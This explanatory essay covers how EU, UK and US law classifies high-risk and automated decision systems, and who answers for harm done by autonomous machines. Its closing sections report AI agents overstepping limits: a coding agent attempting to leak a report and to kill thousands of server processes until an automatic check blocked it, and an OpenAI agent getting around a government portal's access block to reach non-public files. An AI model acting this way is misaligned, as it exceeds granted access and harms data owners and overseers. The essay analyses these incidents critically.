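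The Omnibus also clarified which parts of a product are safety components. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This is a sensible rule, because a convenience feature can still hurt people when it breaks.

Providers that use the Article 6(3) exemption must still enter their systems in a public EU database. The Omnibus deleted two items from the form, including a short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. The entry still lists the condition the provider relies on. A national authority can ask for the full assessment, but a rejected job applicant who looks up the system will no longer find the summary.

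According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the consumer group BEUC criticised the political deal behind the Omnibus for weakening important protections, while the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed opportunity for deeper simplification.

### When is a score a decision?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers fixed rules like Robodebt's as well as AI. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone credit or a job can qualify. Moving someone's email to a junk folder ordinarily wouldn't, though the GDPR's general rules on personal data would still apply.

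There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a significant decision about a person if this is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards.

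Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company might try to avoid it by adding a human step. A bank could have software calculate a credit score and an employee press the button that refuses the loan. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on a similar arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

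The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise nobody would have to answer for the score properly, because the bank making the decision might be unable to explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would say it hadn't decided anything.

Under the ruling, whether Article 22 applies depends on how officials use the score in practice. An official who reads the file and often disagrees with the score is making the decision herself, but if she refuses everyone with a low score, the software has already made it. Applicants can rarely tell which of these is happening, and an organisation that wants to avoid Article 22 has little reason to measure how often its staff disagree with the score.

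In 2025, the Commission proposed changing Article 22 through a separate bill, the Digital Omnibus. The bill would rewrite the right as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate significant decisions. It would also let automation count as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the decision. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that the bill still had to go through the EU's legislative process.

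### Software that sorts job applications

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 400 applications for five warehouse jobs. It uses a program that converts the CVs into one format, removes duplicates and gives every applicant a score from 1 to 100. The program learned to score from the records of people the chain had hired before. A recruiter reads the 30 highest-scoring applications and chooses whom to interview.

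To find out whether the program is high-risk, its provider should first check whether it is an AI system. It is, because it learned from examples how to produce its scores. If all it did was reject anyone without a forklift licence, it would be much less clear that it was an AI system.

The provider then has to compare the program's intended purpose with the list in Annex III, which covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, explicitly including those that analyse and filter job applications. A general-purpose assistant would also be covered if the provider advertised it to recruiters. According to the European Commission, a provider that advertises high-risk uses can't avoid the high-risk classification by excluding those uses in its terms of service. If the provider clearly ruled out recruitment but the supermarket chain used the assistant for it anyway, the chain could take on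 a provider's duties.

Converting CVs and removing duplicates would each meet a condition in Article 6(3), but scoring the applicants would not. Scoring is also profiling, because it evaluates how well a person is likely to do a job, so the exemption would not apply even if the provider could show that the scoring met one of the four conditions.

The provider might sell the converter and the scorer as two programs and claim the exemption for the converter. The Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influenced decisions about individuals. It applies the same approach to AI agents that work through linked actions. The converter could remain exempt only if it were genuinely separable from the scorer and its output weren't used to produce the scores.

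The recruiter's involvement makes no difference at this stage. The Commission gives the example of a ranking tool that is high-risk even though its users can override it, because its rankings are a main input to the decision. The program is therefore high-risk too. From December 2027, it will need people who can understand its scores and overrule them, unless an earlier version was already on the market and its design hasn't changed.

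Small differences in what recruitment software does can change the result under the Commission's draft.

| What the software does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Converts CVs or puts degrees into standard categories | Exempt, as preparation |
| Shows an applicant's job history unaltered | May be outside the list |
| Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has chosen | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
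| Chooses the necessary qualifications itself and writes the description | High-risk |
| Scores applicants' answers to decide who gets an interview | High-risk |
| Labels applicants "low", "medium" or "high risk" after a background check | High-risk |

The difference between the two programs that write job descriptions is easy to miss because neither evaluates applicants. But choosing the qualifications for a job limits who can get it. If the software chose them from past hiring records, it might repeat old discrimination before anyone applied.

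The GDPR raises a separate question about the 370 applicants whose applications the recruiter never read. She made a real choice among the other 30, but the score determined the outcome for these 370. After SCHUFA, a court would probably call that an automated decision, and the chain would then need one of the three exceptions. It might struggle to show that it couldn't have read 400 applications, and consent is doubtful when people may fear that refusing will cost them the job.

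The provider of a program that only converted the CVs and sorted them by vacancy would have much lighter obligations. It would document the exemption and register the program, and the recruiter would still have to read the applications. However, if the software rejected applications with a missing page, it would be deciding who had a chance at the job. In the Commission's example, an exempt system sends an incomplete form back so that the applicant can correct it. A designer can lower a system's impact this way, because the applicant loses a day or two rather than a chance at the job.

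### Britain and the United States

Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser rules. These cover decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, which the Act calls "significant decisions", and that are made without meaningful human involvement. An organisation may generally automate such a decision as long as it tells the person about it and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

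The supermarket chain would find it easier to reject people automatically in Britain than in France. The threshold is about the same, since minor decisions need none of these safeguards in either country. For serious decisions, EU law prohibits full automation with some exceptions, while British law mostly permits it and relies on people to object afterwards. The British approach works best when people understand what has happened to them and have time to complain. A rejected applicant may never suspect that the score was wrong, and somebody else may have the job by the time a person has reviewed it.

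In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget covers federal agencies' use of AI. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on access to employment, housing, credit and government services. As in the EU, human oversight alone doesn't take a system out of the category.

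Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it and give those affected a way to appeal. The memorandum also calls for human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in some circumstances, and they don't apply to other uses of AI. The memorandum doesn't apply to private companies, so it would cover an agency that used the scoring program to hire staff, but it wouldn't cover the supermarket.

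State law may apply to private companies. In 2025, California's privacy agency adopted rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people's employment, housing, education, healthcare or finances. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply. The rules apply where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid them, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, looks at other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who never opened 370 applications would not meet that standard for those applicants.

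### The case for a threshold

Proportionality is a general principle of EU law, under which a measure shouldn't go further than its purpose requires. The high-risk rules are meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a system can hardly affect any of these, requiring its provider to document, test and supervise it would burden the provider without protecting anyone. The European Commission similarly says it keeps the list short to avoid unnecessary burdens for most systems, even in the eight areas.

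The argument is strongest for small companies, because much of the cost of complying with a rule is about the same however many customers a company has. A start-up that sells software for removing duplicate CVs might give up if it needed the same paperwork as a company whose software ranks applicants. The attention argument also applies to regulators, because an authority that had to examine every duplicate finder would have less time for software that cuts off people's benefits.

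The Omnibus shows that legislators take these costs seriously, but it is weaker evidence that the threshold is in the right place. The European Union explained that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready in time. That is a good reason to give companies longer, but it has little bearing on whether a ranking program, for example, should have the duties once the standards exist. The delay also leaves people whom the software scores before December 2027 without the protection of those duties.

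A threshold can also miss harms that are small for each person but large in total. A spam filter that junked messages from people with foreign-sounding names would be outside Annex III of the AI Act, however many people it affected. Rules on discrimination and personal data can still apply to systems that aren't high-risk. But someone has to notice the bias before anyone can enforce those rules, and the Act gives the filter's provider little reason to look for it.

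### Can providers classify themselves?

The company that sells a system decides whether it is high-risk. The law firm Freshfields describes Article 6(3) as letting providers "self-declare" that a listed system is not. This creates a conflict of interest, because declaring that a system is not high-risk saves the provider money but removes safeguards for other people. Honest providers may also get it wrong. In ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN predicts that most providers will make mistakes in applying Article 6(3). A-LIGN sells help with compliance, so he has an interest in thinking so, but a careless provider could go wrong on the profiling exception alone.

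The Act's defenders can reply that others can check a provider's claim that its system is exempt. The provider must write down its reasons before selling the system and show them to an authority on request. A company that buys the system can check whether the provider has registered an exemption. Authorities can reclassify a system, order the provider to correct it, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

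These checks are useful when a provider admits that its system is on the list and claims an exemption, but they are much weaker when the provider decides that the system was never on the list, because then it has nothing to register. For example, the maker of a program that scores job applicants might describe it as a tool for "organising talent data". The authorities could still investigate, but they would have to hear about the program some other way, perhaps through a complaint from a rejected applicant, who may not know that software scored her.

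Governments could instead require an independent body to approve each classification. That would catch more mistakes but bring back much of the cost the exemption is supposed to save. It would also be odd to require an outside opinion on whether a recruitment program is high-risk when the Act doesn't require one on whether a high-risk recruitment program is safe. Of the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones currently need outside assessors. Random inspections would probably be a better use of money, as would restoring the summary of reasons to the public database so that researchers and journalists could look for doubtful claims.

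### How vague are the borders?

Much depends on words of degree, so a provider can understand the rules and still not know how they apply to its own product. A system can be high-risk if it "materially" influences a decision, and the GDPR covers effects that are "similarly significant" to legal ones. The terms "meaningful" human involvement in Britain and "principal basis" for a decision in the United States raise the same difficulty.

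Recruitment is a good example. The Act's introductory text lists searching among the preparatory tasks that can be exempt. But the European Commission treats a tool as high-risk if it finds profiles that match a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist. Most search engines also rank results by how well they match what the user enters. Presumably the high-risk duties don't apply when a recruiter searches for a named applicant's CV, but do apply when software chooses the ten best warehouse workers. A search for "warehouse, five years, forklift" is somewhere in between, and the order of the results could easily determine whom the recruiter calls.

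Guidance has also been slow. The lawyers Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that the Commission was due to publish its guidelines by 2 February 2026. It published a draft in May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Companies had been designing products for two years by then. The GDPR had applied for more than five years before the Court of Justice ruled on whether a credit score could be a decision.

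A more precise rule would have its own problems. If the law exempted any program that showed recruiters at least 50 applicants, providers would show 50 and put the applicants they expected to fail at the bottom. Canada's federal government scores its systems on a questionnaire, which is more precise, but someone still has to choose the questions and the points. A vague standard lets a court look at what the software does, as the Court of Justice did with SCHUFA.

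The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the exemption narrowly, because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. In practice, a provider that can't tell whether its search tool is exempt should treat it as high-risk. This is reasonable in doubtful cases as long as the extra duties do less harm than the mistakes they prevent. An applicant whom the tool wrongly ranks far down the results usually doesn't get the job, while a provider that wrongly treats its tool as high-risk can still sell it.

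## Who answers for harm when a system acts alone?

Some systems will hurt people despite duties to test and supervise them. Suppose a family buys a robot dog that learns from experience. It learns that its battery lasts longer when it gallops, so it gallops around the flat, runs into a small child and injures him. The family used the dog normally, and nobody at the manufacturer programmed it to gallop. It isn't obvious who is to blame.

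### Control and knowledge

The robot dog example comes from Matthias's 2004 article *The responsibility gap*, which introduced the term into debates about autonomous machines. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the ordinary conditions of blame, because nobody controlled or could foresee it. Matthias holds that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives.

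With ordinary products, it is usually clear who meets these conditions. A manual describes what a machine will do, so a user who follows it can control the machine and is responsible for the results. Candles rarely need a manual, because everybody knows how they work. Someone who burns her house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

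Engineers can read a conventional program line by line and correct the mistakes they find. A neural network stores what it has learned across many numerical weights, so engineers have to infer what it has learned from how it behaves in tests. Some machines also keep learning by trial and error while people use them, so they will inevitably make errors. Matthias describes lifts in a tall office building that adapt to the people using them. Their makers may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually become as short as possible, but they can't predict that a lift will one day strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour and make him miss an important meeting. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the makers for that wait, though they might be to blame for selling the lifts without a proper warning.

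*The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) divides the loss of control into a loss of causal control, which is control over what a system can do, and a loss of epistemic control, which depends on understanding how the system does it. For example, engineers may give a car the ability to overtake without being able to explain when it will do so. Inspectors usually approve vehicles by examining one car and assuming that the rest will behave the same way. That assumption may fail if each car learns from its own journeys, and investigators may then struggle to tell a design error from something the car learned from other drivers.

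Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Blaming the weapon itself wouldn't close the gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), Sparrow's reason is that a computer can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Neither Robodebt nor the Tempe crash is a good example of a responsibility gap. People chose Robodebt's averaging rule and kept using it despite the criticism, and Uber's engineers chose to delay emergency braking. The difficulty in such cases is dividing the blame among many people, as it was with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and a failure to follow up accident reports among the causes.

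When many people share responsibility for harm, the person nearest to it may get most of the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Uber's safety driver partly fits the description. She bore some blame, but she hadn't designed the software or decided that one operator per car was enough.

### Answering for a known risk

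People can be responsible for harm they couldn't control when it happened. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, imagine a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She can't steer during the seizure, but she is responsible because she knew the risk and chose to drive. They argue that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible in the same way. He can't predict which mistake it will make, but he knows it might kill civilians.

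This is a good reply to Matthias in many cases. The robot dog's makers knew that the dog could change how it moved and that some of its owners would have small children, so they could have limited its speed without foreseeing galloping in particular. If they didn't think of this, their ignorance is a poor excuse, because it was their job to find out.

Lauwaert and Oimann are less convincing when they call the user the most obvious culprit and extend the argument to someone riding in a self-driving car. A bus passenger also knows that buses sometimes hit cyclists, and nobody blames her when one does. People are blameworthy for taking a known risk only if the risk was unreasonable or they could easily have reduced it. The company that designed the car can reduce the risk much more than its passenger can.

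They accept that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm, but doubt that this would be so terrible. A programmer can stop a machine from repeating its mistake without anyone being punished, and a funeral can honour a victim without a culprit. That may be true, but a programmer will fix the machine only if somebody has the job of finding out what went wrong. The victim's family may also want an explanation and an apology, which only a person can give.

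### The toaster and the floor cleaner

Lawyers face a narrower question than philosophers do, which is whether a machine must have been defective if it did something it shouldn't. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues argued in 2018 that the answer depends on how the machine's makers meant it to comply with the norm it broke.

A toaster's makers are supposed to build it so that it can't electrocute people, rather than rely on it to decide not to. This makes it an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. If it electrocutes someone who switches it on, it has malfunctioned, and ordinary product liability applies. The same is true if the toaster can also give its owner advice about her diet, because that ability played no part in preventing electric shocks.

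For vaguer norms, designers may have to rely on the machine's judgement. If a car is supposed to break a traffic rule when that would prevent a serious accident, its makers can't guarantee that it will never break the rule, only that it will always take certain considerations into account. If the car does so and still chooses badly, that doesn't prove it was defective, just as a wrong diagnosis doesn't prove that a doctor was careless.

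The paper's formal definitions capture this difference. Let C be the set of actions that would count as malfunctions. An implicit agent permits itself only acceptable actions, and every other action open to it is in C. An explicit agent has at least one unacceptable action open to it that is not in C. If the agent takes that action, the victim has been wronged but can't attribute the harm to a malfunction.

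Dyrkolbotn and colleagues apply this to their example of a floor cleaner that might push a toddler down the stairs. They want the manufacturer to label it clearly as needing supervision. If it pushes a child anyway, it has only followed its program, and any blame belongs to people such as the developers or the parents.

A more advanced cleaner might predict how its movements would affect a child and generally avoid hurting her. It would probably be safer, but its safety still couldn't be guaranteed. If it pushed a child, the question would be whether it had a good excuse. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues conclude that product liability would no longer be adequate and the law would need something like a standard of due care for the machine's own behaviour. A machine might count as negligent if it could tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones and still chose an unacceptable one.

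Oddly, the child would then have a weaker claim if her parents had bought the safer machine, because the simple cleaner's manufacturer would be easier to sue. The argument is strong if "defective" means that a product failed to work as its maker intended. It is weaker if, as in European law, a product can be defective simply because it is less safe than people have a right to expect.

### What European product law covers

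The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises product liability rules and counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effects of any ability it has to keep learning after sale.

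The robot dog's maker might reply that the dog was safe when it left the factory and learned to gallop in the family's flat. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. But they can't use this defence if software still under their control caused the defect, and being able to supply updates counts as control. The boy could therefore receive compensation even if Matthias were right that nobody deserved blame.

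The floor cleaner's reasoning would probably matter little either. Parents are surely entitled to expect that a household appliance won't push their daughter down the stairs, however carefully it weighed its options. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' problem returns when every option is dangerous. If a car swerves to avoid one pedestrian and hits another, a court has to decide how safe a choice people may expect from a car in that position, which is close to asking whether the choice was reasonable.

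The directive also helps claimants who can't inspect the software. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer may then try to rebut the presumption.

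One exception nearly preserves Matthias's gap. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Izquierdo Grau's *Development risks defence in the digital age* describes this defence as one of the pillars of product liability law. It could leave a victim of unforeseeable behaviour without compensation. But the defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect, even if the manufacturer didn't know about it. The robot dog's maker could probably have discovered the galloping by testing a few dogs in a flat for a month. National governments may also abolish the defence for particular kinds of product if this serves the public interest and is proportionate.

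As of October 2026, the directive does not yet apply, because it covers only products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text applied the new rules to products sold "after 9 December" and kept the old rules for products sold before that date, so neither covered products first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the wording to "after 8 December" in May. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), older products stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones.

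### Are small harms easier to deal with?

For most low-impact systems, it hardly matters who is to blame. If a toaster burns the toast every morning, its owner wants a refund. Matthias argues that statistics about how often lifts go wrong can't settle who is responsible for a particular failure. But a company can use such statistics to estimate how many of its machines will fail, add the cost of refunds to the price, and pay each customer without investigating who was at fault.

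Failures of low-impact systems also tend to be easy to classify. If a spam filter that is only supposed to move messages deletes one, it has malfunctioned as clearly as the toaster. Ordinary product law can usually deal with such failures, as one would expect from Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' argument.

However, many small losses fall outside product liability. The new directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for work. A filter that deleted someone's family photographs might be covered, but one that hid a party invitation in the junk folder would not. The user would have to rely on her contract with the company or accept the loss, which is tolerable because the loss is so small.

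The same limits exclude some serious losses. If the welfare program wrongly stops a claimant's payments, or software ranks an applicant too low and she misses out on a job, the loss isn't damage to property. The claimant and the applicant would have to use other laws, such as those on public decisions or discrimination. Product liability therefore works best for appliances such as toasters and floor cleaners, and offers little to people harmed by administrative systems, even though those systems most need someone to answer for them.

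The argument from affordable compensation can fail even for a floor cleaner. The manufacturer can easily pay for most of its mistakes, such as missing a corner or knocking over a vase. If the cleaner pushes a toddler down the stairs, product law still applies and an insurer may still pay, but money can't undo a serious injury, so the prospect of compensation doesn't make the cleaner a low-impact system in that case.

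A label saying "use under supervision" may not protect the manufacturer either. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product as well as its instructions, and people buy robotic cleaners so that they can do something else. On a plain reading of the directive, the child's compensation wouldn't shrink because a parent had carelessly left the stair gate open, since a third party's carelessness doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. National law may, however, let the manufacturer recover some of the money from the parent.

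These rules give the manufacturer good reason to make the cleaner too light to push a child, or to keep it well away from stairs. Either change would protect the toddler better than the label, without requiring the cleaner to reason about ethics.

### Strict liability, negligence or legal personhood?

Liability without proof of carelessness is called strict liability. Its main advantage is that victims don't have to bear the cost of a technology that benefits everyone else. Manufacturers can spread that cost over all their customers through slightly higher prices. In a draft of the directive, the Council of the European Union called strict liability the "sole means" of sharing the risks of modern production fairly.

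Dyrkolbotn and colleagues worry that relying on strict liability alone would discourage companies from building machines with ethical judgement. They also worry that it would shield the technology from scrutiny, since a company could pay without anyone examining why its machine acted as it did. The European disclosure rules partly address the worry about scrutiny, although a company that settles early can still keep its software private. The worry about discouraging ethical judgement seems overstated, because companies that must pay for the harm their machines do have a reason to add judgement whenever it would reduce that harm. They would have a reason to leave it out mainly if makers of simple machines could avoid paying by telling customers to supervise the machines.

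Under negligence law, people are liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who wrote software to move an X-ray device up and down a pole but never considered that a patient might be underneath. A technician set the device to the height of the table without realising that the patient was still there, and the device crushed him. A negligence claim suits this case because someone should have foreseen the accident. A finding of negligence also establishes that someone did wrong, which a payment under strict liability does not.

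The directive leaves national negligence law in place. But victims who sue for negligence have to find out who was careless inside a company they know little about, and they get nothing if everyone took reasonable care. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but later withdrew it.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues suggest applying a standard of care to the machine itself, but this would leave open who should pay, because the machine has no money. One answer is to treat its owner like an employer, who often has to pay for wrongs that employees commit at work. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviews work on AI agents, including an article by the legal scholar Lior that develops this analogy. A court could then ask whether the machine behaved as a careful person would have and, if it didn't, make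 the business that put it to work pay for the harm.

Another answer is to make the machine a legal person. Companies already have this status, which lets them own property and pay damages. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues discuss legal personhood for machines "as a mere convenience", a way of holding a machine strictly liable while several businesses share the cost. They don't claim that legal personhood would make the machine anything like a human being, or that explicit ethical agents must have it.

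If the law held machines themselves liable, a company could avoid paying people it injures by assigning liability to a machine with hardly any money. The law could require the company to give the machine enough money or insurance to cover likely claims, but the company would then be paying anyway, so the law could simply require the company to insure itself. Treating machines as agents may also draw attention away from the people who build and use them, an objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher Deborah Johnson.

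The boy the robot dog injured could claim compensation from its manufacturer under strict liability, and his parents could still ask a court to decide whether anyone had known about the galloping and ignored it. Making the dog a legal person would not help the family do either.

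## Can a system's impact be known in advance?

Compensation comes after the damage, but anyone who lets a low-impact system act alone has to judge beforehand that the damage will be small. The main objection to granting autonomy on this basis is that people can get that judgement wrong. Even a correct judgement can become wrong later, without any change to the system.

### Small harms to many people

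A government website logs people out of a long form after ten minutes, and each of them spends five minutes typing everything in again. The harm to each person is minor, but if it happens to three million people, together they lose 250,000 hours, about what 150 people work in a year. A designer who tested the form on a few volunteers would have measured the harm to each person correctly but missed the total.

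Someone can believe that no number of lost minutes is as bad as one ruined life and still agree that saving 250,000 hours justifies a day of a programmer's time.

Small harms are more worrying when they keep falling on the same person. Suppose three taxi companies in a city use software to turn away customers who seem likely to cancel, and each program wrongly turns away 5% of reliable customers. A customer refused by one company can ring another, so each refusal is minor. If the programs err independently, the chance that all three refuse a reliable customer is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. Among 80,000 reliable customers, that would be 10 people.

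If the companies all buy the same program and feed it the same information, the number rises to 4,000, because the program refuses the same people at every company. Each company's error rate is still 5%, so an inspector who checked the companies one at a time would find nothing new. But a refusal was minor only because the customer could ring another company, and these 4,000 people, some of whom will be trying to get home from hospital, can't do that.

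Real programs probably fall between these two cases. Buying from different suppliers may help less than expected, since Cheung, Maier and Lieder found a similar bias towards doing nothing in language models from three companies. But Xu, Zhu and Yan found that biases about protected groups varied between models, so the models' mistakes wouldn't overlap completely. Companies may also share components without knowing it. *Assured Autonomy* points out that autonomous systems rely on open-source software and a long supply chain that nobody controls, and that they inherit the weaknesses of their components.

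One advantage of sharing a program is that its supplier can correct a mistake for everybody at once. But somebody has to find the mistake and want to correct it, and with Robodebt that took years.

### A change of setting

A landlord sets a flat's thermostat to let the temperature fall to 14 degrees at night. The tenant is a healthy student, who buys a thicker duvet. When he moves out, a frail woman of 85 moves in, and the same setting could make her seriously ill. The thermostat works as it did before, and every test its maker ran is still accurate.

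*Assured Autonomy* recommends that people who vouch for a system state what they do and don't guarantee, and update their argument as the system's surroundings change. The landlord could easily do this by noting that the setting is safe for healthy adults and rechecking it whenever a new tenant moves in.

A gradual change is harder to catch. When people use email mainly for newsletters and gossip, a spam filter can't do much harm. Because the filter works well, people come to rely on email, and eventually a hospital starts emailing its appointment letters instead of posting them. Now a misfiled message can make a patient miss her scan. The filter's mistakes have become more serious partly because it works well, and there was no particular day on which the company should have reviewed it.

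This is a good argument against permanent labels, but it doesn't show that impact is unknowable. A designer can sometimes choose a limit that suits every likely setting. If the thermostat never let a flat fall below 18 degrees, it would be much safer for the old woman, and the student would have a slightly higher heating bill.

### Minor steps with a serious result

A woman asks an AI assistant to tidy her affairs while she works abroad for three months. It cancels a bank card she no longer carries and moves messages from companies into an archive folder. She could easily reverse either step. But her home insurance renewal is charged to that card. The payment fails, the insurer's warnings go into the archive, and the policy lapses a week before a pipe bursts. If the assistant had asked her about each step separately, she would probably have approved both.

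Both steps were easy to undo until the pipe burst. Judging each step separately also misses the harm, which came from combining them.

Something similar can happen with real agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes incidents at the company involving Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Trying another place after a failed upload is ordinary, but here it would have leaked the report. In another, during a long session, the agent tried to stop processes on about two thousand pods, which are groups of programs that run together on a company's servers. Stopping one stuck process is routine maintenance, but stopping this many, along with some deletions the agent had queued, would have destroyed training work in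 progress on hundreds of processors.

An automatic check blocked the agent both times. Anthropic picked these incidents to promote that check, so they are evidence that such incidents happen, but not of how often they happen.

Nobody can test every sequence of steps beforehand. An agent with 20 kinds of action has 20<sup>10</sup>, or about ten trillion, possible sequences of 10 actions. Most would be harmless or pointless, but no tester could check them all to find the harmful ones. Limiting what the agent can access is easier. An assistant without access to the woman's bank can't cancel her card, whatever sequence of actions it takes.

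### Loss of skill

Suppose software takes over changes of address in the welfare office. Each one is trivial, and the officials have more time for serious files. But an official who has processed a thousand changes of address has learned what an ordinary one looks like. When a claimant moves three times in two months, she may wonder whether he is running from someone. A newer colleague who has never processed any may not think of it. The office gradually gets worse at the work it kept for people, though no single automated change of address causes the decline.

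This is a problem for the attention argument, because handling some trivial cases also prepares people for serious ones. Asking officials to approve each change of address wouldn't help much, since people learn little from clicking "yes".

Some skills can be lost without much harm, such as lighting a fire without matches. Losing a skill matters when people need it to take over from a failed machine or to tell whether the machine is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's agents, points out that programmers can run code to see if it works, while checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Where checking the work takes the same expertise as doing it, people who lose that expertise can no longer supervise the machine.

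A figure from the same study makes the worry plausible. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People have good reason to intervene less as a tool improves, but they also get less practice. The figure doesn't show that anyone became less skilled. To find that out, researchers would have to test the same people without the tool, both before it was introduced and long afterwards. They would also have to distinguish lost skill from lapsed attention, which was the problem in Tempe, where the safety driver still knew how to brake.

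### One agent, many jobs

A spam filter has only one job, so its maker can list everything it can do to a message and consider what would happen if it did each of these things wrongly. That is much harder for a general-purpose AI agent. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes how AI models went from answering questions to running code, managing files and completing tasks across several applications, with less human oversight and more room to misread what the user wants. In Raji and Bashir's travel example, a system that only generates text can suggest an itinerary, while an agent can also book it and make sure it doesn't clash with other plans.

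An office manager might ask an agent to sort a folder of invoices in the morning and pay them in the afternoon. A sorting mistake puts an invoice in the wrong folder, while a payment mistake sends money to the wrong company. If her employer classifies the agent by its most dangerous job, she will have to approve every file it moves, but if the employer classifies it by its usual job, the agent will send money with nobody watching. The EU's AI Act largely relies on providers to classify their own systems by intended purpose, which is an awkward fit for a product whose purpose changes from one task to the next.

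Agents also make the other problems worse. Thousands of companies may use agents built on one model, so those agents could all make the same mistake. Each new request can put an agent in a different setting, and people use agents to combine steps. According to figures from the consultancy KPMG, cited by Raji and Bashir, about 11% of organisations had deployed agents in the first quarter of 2025 and 42% in the third. If those figures are roughly right, many organisations had only a few months to work out what their agents might do.

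### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending online visited a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, researchers and academics typically use the portal for aggregated data, and the agent first sought ordinary access to its statistics. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent got around the block and reached files that weren't public.

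The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its own review had found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". The agents' visits to three other Australian websites, which the government also looked into, appeared entirely normal.

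The delay was more serious. Information Age dates the incident to 18 June. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, twelve weeks later, and the government told the public two weeks after that. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports OpenAI's explanation that it learned of the breach only in August. By that account, the breach went unnoticed for weeks, and the government remained unaware of it even after OpenAI found out. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

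Hardly anyone would have thought that looking up health spending needed supervision. Little harm came of it, mostly because of what the portal contained. An agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle to get around could do the same on a site that holds patients' records, so the good outcome is weak evidence that the agent was a low-impact system. The agent also entered part of a system without its owner's permission, which is wrong even if nobody is harmed.

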